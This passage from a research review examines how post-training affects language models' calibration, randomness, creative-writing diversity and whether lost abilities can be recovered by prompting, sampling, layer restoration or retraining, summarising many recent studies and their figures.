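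p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the answer's chance of being right, and it is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. At p = 0.6, a stated confidence of 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while 100% gives 0.20. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that a reward for correctness alone encourages guessing.

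*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on three small post-trained models. Rewarding only correctness left them the most overconfident, while a reward based on the Brier score gave good calibration.

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model samples. A model that writes "95%" after nearly every answer will rarely write "60%", so training has little chance to reinforce it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first fine-tuning the model to use a wide range of confidence levels, with targets based on the model's own repeated attempts. This improved both calibration and discrimination on 16 benchmarks.

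These rewards correct the model's stated confidence, but they don't require its samples to vary, because the expected reward is still highest when the model always gives its best answer. A model could learn to report 60% confidence in an answer accurately and still give that answer every time.

### When every sample agrees

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) studies how often this uniformity occurs and how it affects uncertainty estimates. Its title refers to the loss of variety among answers rather than the usual drop in benchmark scores. Liu drew ten answers at T = 1 from a post-trained Qwen3-14B for each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. All ten answers agreed on between 40% and 79% of the questions, depending on how the answers were grouped. The lower figure comes from grouping answers that shared enough two-character sequences.

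Liu also tested the base model on the first 200 questions. The base model had a single group on 1.0% of questions and averaged 9.3 groups, while the post-trained model had a single group on 28.5% and averaged 3.6. Other post-trained models had a single group on far fewer questions, such as 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.5% for a version of Tülu 3. Liu ran compressed versions of all these models.

The share also depends on the length of the answers. Liu cut them off at 40 tokens in the main experiment. In a test on 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the share from 32% to 8%, partly because longer texts are less likely to look alike by this measure.

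The higher figure, 79%, comes from grouping answers by their embeddings and is less reliable. In a check on 50 questions with another model, one embedding network put all ten answers in a single group on 78% of the questions, and a second did so on 92%. The number of groups one network found for a question was almost uncorrelated with the number the other found (r = 0.03). This gives reason to doubt that either network can identify when two answers agree, although Liu reads the check as independent confirmation.

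Uncertainty estimates based on sampling cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones on uniform questions, where all the sampled answers fall into one group. One common method computes the entropy across groups, which is zero when there is only one, so right and wrong answers get the same score and AUROC is exactly 0.50. The average entropy of the model's next-token predictions had an AUROC of 0.60 on those questions, only slightly better than chance. On school mathematics, a similar measure reached 0.72. When Liu kept only the half of the problems with the lowest entropy, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.2%.

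Liu compared how varied the base and post-trained models' answers were on TruthfulQA, but not how well that variety identified errors. The comparison therefore doesn't show that post-training destroyed a useful signal. A base model whose answers fall into nine or ten groups on almost every question may also fail to distinguish doubtful answers from sound ones.

Liu then rescaled the token entropy with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that maps a score to the chance of being right. ECE fell from 0.182 to 0.021, but the Brier score fell only from 0.285 to 0.247. The model was right on 54.6% of the questions, so giving every answer a confidence of 54.6% would result in a Brier score of 0.546 × 0.454, or 0.248. The rescaled confidence was accurate on average but hardly better than giving the same number every time.

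*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports a similar gap for stated confidence. On one dataset, Platt scaling cut the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini from 0.329 to 0.031, but the model's Brier score fell only from 0.337 to 0.235, just below the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% to everything.

### Confidence in recent models

Calibration varies too much among current models to generalize. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of leading models on multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Two models beat the human tester, and newer models were not always better calibrated.

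Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found a similar spread when models read values from images of charts and tables. Claude Fable 5 stated an average confidence of 89% and was right 97% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 98% and was right 84% of the time. These averages show which model was overconfident, but not whether either was less confident when it was wrong.

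Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was overconfident about solving research mathematics problems, but still had some ability to tell which ones it could solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, they had the model choose open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that remained after checks, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have got by answering 50% every time.

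However, its AUROC was 0.71, close to model A's. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use its estimates to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed. The AUROC is only a rough estimate because there were just nine successes, some of which shared the same argument.

Stated confidence can also fail to discriminate between correct and incorrect answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age from written answers. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the judgement was correct or tended to be higher when it was wrong. The task is narrow, and a model that cannot judge age from the text would have no basis for being more confident in one answer than another.

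None of these tests included the models' base versions, so they can't show whether post-training caused the overconfidence or the missing discrimination.

### Hidden or lost uncertainty

A model that has learned to answer decisively may still have information about which of its answers are doubtful. Kadavath and colleagues' temperature experiment supports this, because changing the temperature adds no knowledge. If one temperature setting restores calibration on several tests, the model's probabilities must already have helped separate reliable answers from doubtful ones.

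Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. When the answer appeared as the model's own reply, average confidence was 16 points higher as measured by P(True) and 18 points higher when the model stated a percentage. Moving the answer to the user's message improved calibration without retraining.

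This shows that part of the overconfidence comes from the presentation. It is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because the researchers asked about all four options for each question, three of which were wrong. Lowering confidence in every option equally would improve an overconfident model's calibration even if the model could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

Retraining gives another kind of evidence. *Know When You're Wrong* reports that supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning can restore reliable confidence while keeping the performance gains. But such training might teach a model which kinds of question are usually hard instead of revealing uncertainty it already represented. Kadavath and colleagues faced this problem when they trained base models to predict whether they could answer a question. After training on trivia alone, their largest model predicted its own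 correctness with an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.61 when the task was to supply the last word of a passage.

A more direct test would be to train one predictor on a base model's internal activations and another of the same kind on those of its safety-trained successor, then compare the two on new subjects. If both predictors separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, and only the successor's stated confidence had become uninformative, the successor would still encode its uncertainty internally but no longer express it.

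The comparison would need to allow for changes in accuracy. If training corrects all of the base model's low-confidence mistakes but none of its high-confidence ones, AUROC could fall even though the model answers more questions correctly and its confidence on the remaining questions has not changed. Testing both models on questions that neither always gets right would reduce this problem.

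## Randomness and creative writing

Some tasks require varied answers. A model that says 7 every time a user asks for a random number from 0 to 10 has failed, even though 7 is an acceptable answer. Such tasks can help distinguish lost capability from a change in default behaviour. A model has lost some capability if it repeats itself even when the user asks for variety, and its base model did better. If it repeats itself by default but varies its answers when asked, training may have changed only the default.

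### Choosing a number at random

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base model Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three came from successive stages of Tülu 3 (supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning), and the fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct. All four had general post-training, so the results don't isolate the effect of safety training.

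West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The post-trained models favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. Measured by the chi-squared statistic, the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from a uniform distribution as the base model's.

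All the models came closer to uniform when asked for ten numbers at once, and at 70 billion parameters the three Tülu versions came closer than the base model. But the Tülu versions did so by avoiding repeats. Only about one in 650 truly random sequences of ten numbers from 0 to 10 has no repeats, yet for every post-trained model the most common number of repeats was zero. The base model most often produced three repeats, as a truly random process does.

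West and Potts raised the temperature for the 8-billion-parameter models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. These models were still further from uniform than the base model, but much of the added randomness went into outputs that were not valid numbers, so the check did not compare the models at an equal spread over the eleven numbers.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) calculates the probability of each number directly, which avoids sampling noise. In all 15 pairs of base and post-trained models, the post-trained model was further from uniform. For numbers from 1 to 30, making Llama 3.1 8B's choices uniform would require moving 10.7% of its probability to other numbers, compared with 62.3% for the Instruct version. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B gave 17 practically every time.

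Post-training strengthened the base models' bias against the first and last numbers in the range. The base models chose these numbers 30% to 60% as often as the numbers between them, and the post-trained models almost never chose them. The post-trained models also largely avoided multiples of ten, which the base models did not.

The most common number often changed after training. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B gave 17 most often, 17.8% of the time. After post-training, it almost never gave 17 and gave 15 in 99.3% of cases. Lowering the base model's temperature would have made 17 more common, so post-training did more than sharpen the existing distribution.

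These results are evidence of a lost skill, because the prompts asked for random numbers and the base models came closer to providing them. However, Ansari's comparison was slightly uneven, since the base models saw two example requests with answers and the post-trained models saw none.

### Games against an opponent who knows the odds

In rock paper scissors, a predictable player loses to anyone who works out the pattern. The safest approach is a mixed strategy, which means choosing each move at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose a model plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent who knows this will always play paper. The model then wins 20% of rounds and loses 50%, for an average net score of −30 per 100 rounds. If it chooses each move at random with equal probability, no opponent can push its expected score below zero.

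West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could read the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. They also tested a version of hide and seek in which the model chose a hiding place and the program searched one. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter models. Net scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

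| | Rock paper scissors: won | Lost | Net | Hide and seek: won | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random player | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 71.4 |
| Base model | 34.4% | 49.4% | −15.0 | 75.5% | 24.5% | 51.0 |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning | 26.4% | 47.7% | −21.3 | 53.1% | 46.9% | 6.2 |
| Tülu, preference optimisation | 21.2% | 55.2% | −34.0 | 34.9% | 65.1% | −30.2 |
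| Tülu, full recipe | 22.3% | 55.9% | −33.6 | 33.2% | 66.8% | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | 17.0% | 67.1% | −50.1 | 31.0% | 69.0% | −38.0 |

The model loses at hide and seek whenever it picks its most likely hiding place, so its loss rate is roughly the average probability of that place. By this estimate, Llama-Instruct loses 69% of the time and the base model 24.5%, compared with 14.3% for a player that chooses uniformly at random. In the Tülu models, nearly all the decline in performance came from supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and the final reinforcement learning stage changed little.

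An ordinary opponent can't read a model's probabilities, so these scores measure a model's worst-case losses rather than its usual ones. Still, anyone who can query the model many times could estimate those probabilities. The post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which an observant opponent could exploit. A model may play predictably even if it understands the game. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) cites research in which models stated the correct mixed strategy but still made biased choices.

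West and Potts suggest that predictability could sometimes be good for safety, because mixed strategies are useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings. But no developer in the study intended to make a model worse at hide and seek, so any safety benefit from the decline was accidental.

Of the ten models, those that scored higher on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of standard tests, tended to do worse on the random-number tasks and games. West and Potts think this trade-off may be fundamental. But all ten models are versions of Llama 3.1, and the same pattern would appear if post-training raised test scores and reduced randomness for unrelated reasons.

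### What a random number generator can fix

A model with access to software doesn't need to produce randomness itself. It can have a program pick a number from 1 to 3 and play the corresponding move, and an opponent gains nothing by knowing this strategy. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models sample poorly on their own, but sufficiently powerful models can generate fairly good random numbers with tools or by working through the steps of a generator in writing. For an agent with such tools, the loss that West and Potts measured may matter little.

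But the model has to use the tool correctly. Programmers often give a random number generator a fixed starting value, called a seed, so that they can reproduce their results. If a model does this and runs the code afresh for each request, it will get the same "random" number every time. Only the more powerful models reliably followed instructions to avoid this.

Without tools, even leading models are bad at random sampling. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models to sample from 15 distributions in 1,000 separate requests each, and ten of the models failed on every distribution. When the models wrote multiple-choice questions, they also failed to spread the correct answers evenly over the options. Zhao and colleagues did not compare these models with base models, so the failures don't show a loss of capability.

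A random number generator is also less useful when there is no list of options. It can select one of ten story plots, but the model has to produce the ten plots first.

### The poetry contest

West and Potts also asked the 70-billion-parameter models for four-line poems on everyday topics. People recruited online compared pairs of poems by the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu model. Separate contests for each of four topics determined the most original, most pleasant and most preferred poem.

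| Contests won | Base model | Llama-Instruct | Tülu, full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most original | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Most pleasant | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Most preferred | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The trial was small, with 15 poems and 60 comparisons per contest, so each poem appeared in only eight comparisons on average. Picking only the winner also favours a model whose poems vary a lot in quality, since one of its five entries may be exceptional even if the average is not. The base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference, but one of them won a contest.

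By a common definition, a work is creative if it is both novel and valuable. A random string of words, for example, is novel but worthless. The base model won the contest on novelty, but the preference results give no reason to think these readers found its poems more valuable. The contest therefore doesn't support the claim that the base model was more creative.

The result looks more like a learned preference than a lost skill. The prompts asked for a poem on a topic but did not ask for originality. In the ratings, preference correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08, so a model trained on such preferences would learn to write pleasant poems. To find out whether post-training also removed a skill, researchers would have to ask every model for an original poem and judge both its novelty and quality.

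### What readers and writers prefer

A story's value depends on who judges it. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) paired ten prizewinners from a flash fiction competition with stories that GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. Readers who didn't know which was which enjoyed GPT-4o's story more in 67% of ratings.

The readers also chose a definition of kitsch and said which story was kitschier. Those who defined it as sentimental or emotionally manipulative writing picked GPT-4o's story in 85% of their ratings, while those who defined it as bad art picked that story in only 32%. Many readers apparently noticed the sentimentality and enjoyed the story anyway. Klinge and colleagues attribute this appeal partly to RLHF, which rewards what people like, but they did not test a model without RLHF.

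In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from graduate writing programmes, competed with three AI models to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The same writers then judged pairs of passages blind, excluding their own work. They preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time when the models had only a prompt with examples. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. Judges without writing training consistently preferred the AI passages.

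The reversal shows that the style that experts disliked was not a fixed limit of GPT-4o. But fine-tuning gave the model far more of each author's writing than the prompt did, so it may have taught the model a new skill rather than uncovered one it already had. The prompts also specified the content of each passage, so the task mainly tested style. Both this study and the one on kitsch appeared in 2026 but used models from 2024, so their preference figures may not hold for the latest models.

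Another possible measure of a taste for safe writing is how surprising a text is. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave 28 models the beginnings of professional short stories and compared each model's next sentence with the writer's. Measured by the model's log loss, the writers' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising as the model's own. The gap was wider for instruction-tuned models than for base models.

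Part of this gap comes from the comparison itself, because a model has an advantage in predicting text it sampled itself. Sui also found a gap on measures designed to reduce this advantage. But the models were only continuing a story as they normally would, so their predictable sentences don't show that they can't write surprising ones.

### Better stories that are more alike

Readers judge a single story's originality against what they have read before, but the variety of a collection depends on how much its stories differ from one another. *Echoes in AI* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which an AI assistant appeared to make individual writers more creative but made their stories less diverse as a group.

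An invented example shows how both can happen. Ten writers working alone produce ten different plots, and readers give each story 5 out of 10 for novelty. An assistant then suggests the same lighthouse plot to all ten, and six accept. Readers who see just one of these six stories give it 6, so the average score rises to 5.6. But 15 of the 45 pairs of stories now share a plot. Each writer who took the suggestion gained from it, but someone who reads the whole collection now finds five different plots instead of ten.

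*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) looked for this sameness in stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts came from an online writing forum, where people had posted their own stories. Human annotators read one story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. In 28 comparisons, the first story was by one model, and the other two were by a different model and a human. The annotators chose the other model's story 91% of the time.

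Human stories were also often closer to a model's story than to each other. In the 11 comparisons that tested this, annotators matched a human story with the model's story 73% of the time. Similarly, if four human stories were points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, a story in the middle would be 0.71 from each corner, while the corners would be at least 1 apart. A model that always writes near the middle will produce stories that resemble every human author's but vary much less. Thennal and Hatzel used automatic judges to confirm the overall pattern on thousands of comparisons. *StoryScope* (2026) used different methods and also found that stories by five AI models formed a tight cluster, well separated from human ones.

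When Thennal and Hatzel showed the models all the earlier AI stories and asked for one as different from them as possible, the new stories still resembled each other more than they resembled human stories. This looks like a limit of skill, because the prompt asked for variety. But the study can't show that post-training caused it. The only base model they tried did not write coherent stories, so they left it out.

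### The same names again and again

Character names make this kind of repetition easy to count. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* covers 44,782 stories that 20 models and model variants wrote in four languages between May and July 2026. It measures the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name:

Σ c(c − 1) / ( N(N − 1) )

Here c is the number of characters with a given name, N is the total number of characters, and the sum runs over all names. The average was 7.3%, about what a model would get by drawing from 14 equally common names. In French, Léo accounted for 16.6% of the generated characters but only 0.7% of births.

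Banning each model's 20 favourite names reduced the average to about 1.6%, but the models developed new favourites, such as Hemlock for Gemma. The share of English characters whose names appear in official records of real names fell from 52% to 20%. The same thing happens with random numbers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model that usually picked 42 switched to 37 in 52% of requests when told not to pick 42.

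In a different method that worked much better, the model wrote a story with blanks for the names and proposed five sets of names with a probability for each. Software then drew one set at random. This alone cut the chance of a shared name by 89%. When the software also rejected names that had become too common, the chance fell to 0.4%. The models could therefore supply many more names than they normally used, so the repetition came from a preference for certain names. It is less clear whether post-training created that preference, because the study did not compare base and post-trained versions.

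Three readers compared pairs of stories without knowing how the names had been chosen. They showed no significant preference between the new names and the usual ones. This may be because someone who reads two stories at a time can't see repetition across hundreds of them.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to find where such favourites come from. They used simple requests such as "Write a story" to generate 20,000 stories from four current models. At least one of 11 words, including the names Elias and Elara, appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and more than half featured a lighthouse.

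These words were rare in the post-training data for one of the models, Olmo 3, where only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories contained any of them. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preferred replies for preference optimisation and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Post-training seems to have greatly amplified a small part of that data, though the study did not test which stage was responsible.

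Hamilton and Mimno suggest a possible link to safety training. Many of the other post-training stories contained adult content or copyrighted characters, so a model trained to avoid both might end up writing gentle stories about lighthouse keepers. They did not test this idea. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same data, except for leaving out the examples that discourage such content for one copy, and then compare how often lighthouses appear in each copy's stories.

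## Whether a missing ability is erased or unexpressed

A model that sets most of its stories in lighthouses may still be able to write stories set elsewhere. That ability is unexpressed if a different prompt, more samples or slight retraining brings it back, and erased if no such low-effort method does. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that psychologists similarly distinguish what a person has stored in memory from what the person can recall at a given moment.

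An evaluator can try several methods of recovering an ability, starting with the one that takes the least effort. If any method succeeds, training did not erase the ability, unless the method itself supplied what was missing. Failure is weaker evidence, because a method that takes more effort might still work.

### A different prompt

A model that reliably succeeds with a new prompt has the ability under at least some conditions, which is all the conditional analysis requires. If the model fails, the evaluator may just not have found the right wording.

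A new prompt can also give away part of the answer. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) checks for this. A version of Qwen3-8B had learned to turn requests into exact workflows, but after training on a new task it failed all 408 test requests. When the prompt named the procedure each request needed, the model completed 70% of them. The original Qwen3-8B, which had never learned these workflows, was also given the procedure names. It selected the right procedure 93% of the time but completed no workflow correctly, so the trained model must have kept the rest of the skill.

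Prompts can bring back variety too. Zhang and colleagues, who blame mode collapse partly on raters' preference for familiar text, developed verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several replies and a probability for each. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any request. Such a model tells the same joke each time it is asked for one about coffee, but it gives five different jokes when asked for five with their probabilities, because the most typical reply to that request is a list of different jokes.

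In creative writing, verbalized sampling made replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those requested one at a time. Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 at different stages of its training. The base model's poems scored 45.4% on an embedding-based measure. After supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, the score was 10.8% for poems requested one at a time and about 30% with verbalized sampling, which therefore recovered a little over half of the lost diversity. Some of the remaining loss may just be because the trained model writes fewer incoherent poems.

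People also rated pairs of replies from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list, while for poems and stories the probabilities mattered more.

Later experiments found little benefit from asking for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) added up the quality scores of a model's distinct answers and divided the total by the highest possible one. With 200 answers to each open-ended question, GPT-4o scored 24.8% when the prompt asked for every answer it could think of, and 19.6% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. The score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model dropped from 26.1% to 23.8%. On questions with a fixed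 set of answers, such as the days of the week, asking for probabilities raised Llama's score by about one point.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Gacha Decoding*, that plain lists often beat verbalized sampling in tests that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They suggest that their result differs from the earlier one because they tuned list length and drew up to 512 replies per prompt, while earlier studies drew about 8 to 32.

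Models can still produce many different answers when prompted differently, but if those answers are worse, the ability is only partly recovered. Liu and colleagues tested 18 open models. Out of 50 answers, a randomly chosen model gave an average of 13.7 distinct ones when asked for one at a time and 27.8 when asked for all of them at once. Asking for all of them at once also lowered average quality from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and answers further down a list tended to be worse.

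Geng and colleagues dealt with this by counting only replies whose quality score was above 95% of the average for the model's ordinary replies. In their method, the model lists options for one decision at a time, such as a story's setting and then its main character, and software picks among them at random. On everyday chat requests, the method made 256 replies from Opus 4.8 about seven times as diverse as ordinary sampling did. Diversity fell by half when Opus chose from its own lists, because it favoured options near the middle instead of choosing at random, even though it could think of the other options.

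### More samples

Drawing more samples requires money and a way to recognise a good answer, but no clever prompt. If a good answer turns up after many attempts, training has made it rare but has not removed it. If none turns up, good answers may still be possible but too rare to appear, as they were for some of the problems that models failed to solve in 256 attempts.

Ordinary sampling is a poor test of how much variety a collapsed model can produce. Geng and colleagues drew 128 ordinary replies to chat requests from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. By the Vendi score, these were only as varied as about 2.4 completely different good replies. With their method, the same model reached 10.1. An evaluator who only drew more ordinary samples might have concluded that the model could produce few distinct good replies.

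### Describing instead of performing

A model that fails at a task may still be able to describe the correct result. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, published in July 2026, tests this with random choices. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. In 200 separate requests, it answered A every time. But when they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

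The error is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, always answering A gives an error of 0.30. Across five such tasks, the average error was 0.43 to 0.52 with eight prompts for one outcome at a time, even when the model reasoned step by step. It fell to 0.03 with two prompts for a list of examples or for the probabilities.

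These tasks are weak evidence of knowledge, because the prompt stated the distribution and the model only had to repeat it. The researchers' survey test is more informative. They took 100 questions from American opinion polls and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 invented people. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real results. When they asked the model to estimate the results directly, its estimates were 0.22 away. The direct estimates were closer than the pooled answers even on the 25 questions where those estimates were worst.

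Post-training seems to widen this gap by making sampling worse. In three model families, the average sampling error was about 0.2 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the post-trained ones. The researchers did not isolate safety training, and GPT-4o, which they used for the main comparison of describing and sampling, has no public base model. More recent models also sample badly. In *UnpredictaBench*, models drew 100 samples for each of 448 problems and passed a problem if their samples were statistically consistent with the right distribution. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed 15% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%. The small Qwen3.5 2B passed 18%.

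The task determines whether the relevant capability is describing a distribution of answers or sampling from it. A model that can describe the distribution well has the ability needed to predict a poll. Simulating an argument among 100 voters requires 100 separate answers that differ as real people's would. Similarly, a person can know that a fair coin lands heads half the time and still lack the skill to make up a convincing series of flips.

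If a base model can sample from a distribution and its safety-trained successor can only describe it, the successor has kept its knowledge of the distribution but lost the ability to sample from it. Software can often compensate by drawing at random from the probabilities the model gives, but only when the model can list the options. This works for a poll question but not for the next remark in a conversation.

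If a model can neither perform a task nor describe it, it is more likely to have lost the ability. This isn't conclusive, because some skills are hard to put into words.

### Restoring some of the original weights

Anyone who has both the base model and the post-trained one can put some of the base model's weights back. A model's weights are arranged in layers, which process text one after another. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) replaced a block of neighbouring layers in post-trained models with the same layers from the base models. This method, which they call selective layer restoration, needs no training and doesn't make the model slower to run.

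To choose which layers to restore, they used simple requests such as "Generate a random integer in the range [0, 5]". For each possible block of layers, they measured how much probability the hybrid model gave to valid answers and how evenly it spread that probability among them. They then picked the block with the most even spread among those that kept at least 90% of the post-trained version's probability of a valid answer. They restored six layers in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 in Qwen2.5 7B and 11 in Gemma 2 9B.

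The same blocks also raised the diversity of poems, stories and jokes by an average of 42.5%, while quality as scored by another AI model fell by 2.1%. On questions with many right answers, such as naming a national park, the share of right answers that the models gave at least once rose by 169.5%, and precision fell by 1.8%. Averaging all the weights of the base and post-trained models raised diversity in creative writing less (27.3%) and lowered quality more (6.0%).

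Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the network changed little, so the location of the restored layers matters. The comparison with the final layers is harder to interpret for Qwen, because the block the researchers report choosing, layers 12 to 27, is already the last 16 of that model's 28 layers.

The hybrids also solved more school mathematics problems than the post-trained models, at every number of attempts from 1 to 64. But the test included only problems that the post-trained model had failed when it always chose its most likely next token. A different model of equal ability would probably do better on those problems, so some of the gain may come from how they were selected.

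Recovering varied answers by restoring old layers is weaker evidence that the post-trained model kept its variety than recovering them with a prompt, because the old layers come from a model that never lost it. Success does show that much of the loss came from changes to those layers, and that the remaining layers can still support varied answers. A failure might only mean that the old and new layers don't work together. All three models are small, and the comparison covers their whole post-training.

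A lost ability can also be restored gradually. In the study that compared describing with sampling, researchers scaled the difference between Qwen2.5's base and post-trained weights up and down. The model's sampling error rose with the size of the change, from 0.20 with none of it to 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 when it was increased by a quarter.

### Brief retraining

The test that takes the most resources is to train the model again briefly and see whether the ability returns, but this training can also teach the ability from scratch. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuning on programs written by people brought models closer to the human level of variety even when they had started above it. Those models were not recovering variety, so the same data could have taught less varied models something new instead of restoring an old ability.

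An evaluator therefore needs a control model that never had the ability. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses one. The researchers trained a network on artificial sequences generated by rules at several levels, then fine-tuned it on sequences that left out some of the rules. They then retrained it on the original sequences and counted the steps until the missing rules appeared almost as often as they had before fine-tuning. Their control was the same kind of network trained from random weights.

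After moderate fine-tuning, the network relearned most of the missing rules much faster than the new network learned them. This advantage disappeared after longer fine-tuning. The rules were at first unexpressed and later, for practical purposes, erased. The exception was the lowest-level rules, which the new network learned in very few steps. The fine-tuned network took longer because it first had to undo the suppression, so slow relearning doesn't always mean that an ability was hard to keep.

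Another safeguard is to retrain on data that can't teach the ability. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that models regained lost mathematical skill after brief training on chat replies from sources unrelated to mathematics. Those replies are unlikely to have taught mathematics, so the skill must have been largely intact.

A similar experiment shows that a change of style can look like a loss of reasoning. Researchers trained several models on another model's answers to everyday chat requests. The trained models mostly kept their scores on tests of multiple-choice knowledge and instruction following, but some became much worse at competition mathematics. Removing the mathematics from the chat data made no difference. Even answers from stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, could make Qwen models worse.

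The researchers then put a label, either mode A or mode B, in the system prompt, which is the text that sets up a conversation. The other model's answers appeared in training only under mode B. The trained model was worse at mathematics in mode B but not in mode A, so the same weights could still do the mathematics. The researchers think the model had learned to reason in an unfamiliar style that it was bad at using.

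However, the training included mode A, which may have helped preserve the old way of reasoning, so the result doesn't show that a model trained only on another model's answers keeps its ability. To address this, the researchers briefly trained the weakened models on chat answers that the same models had written before the change, and most of their mathematical performance usually returned. But at least one model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained with all its weights free to change, got worse under both labels and did not fully recover.

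None of this training was meant to make models safer, but safety training can also use another model's text. For example, GPT-4o mini wrote the refusals in Sun and colleagues' experiment. If reasoning declines after such training, the cause might be the other model's style rather than the refusals themselves.

If brief retraining fails to restore an ability, the result is also ambiguous, because a longer run might succeed. Li and colleagues therefore could not tell from retraining their models on text prediction whether the models had permanently lost anything.

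### Cost of recovery

Since abilities can come back easily, slowly or only in part, a graded measure describes them better than a choice between erased and unexpressed. One candidate is the cost of returning a model to its earlier level of performance. Leike's proposal to measure the alignment tax in extra computation is similar, but it counts only the cost of running the model. To separate recovery from new learning, an evaluator can compare the cost with that of teaching a model that never had the ability:

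saving = 1 − (cost of recovery / cost of learning from scratch)

If a model regains an ability in 200 training steps and a control model needs 10,000 to learn it, the saving is 98%. A saving near zero means little useful trace of the ability remains. The saving is negative if recovery takes longer than learning from scratch, as it did for the lowest-level rules. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured human memory in much the same way, by how much less work it took to relearn a list.

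The measured effort of recovering an ability is only an upper limit, because someone may find a method that takes less. When researchers discovered that asking a model for a list brings back much of the variety in its outputs, recovering that variety became easier, although the models had not changed.

A more serious objection is that users bear much of the cost:

| Method | Who can use it | What it costs |
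|---|---|---|
| Different prompt | Anyone who knows the prompt | Often a longer reply to every request |
| More samples | Anyone who can pick out a good answer | Another reply for each attempt |
| Description plus random choice | Anyone with suitable software | Some setup and a longer reply |
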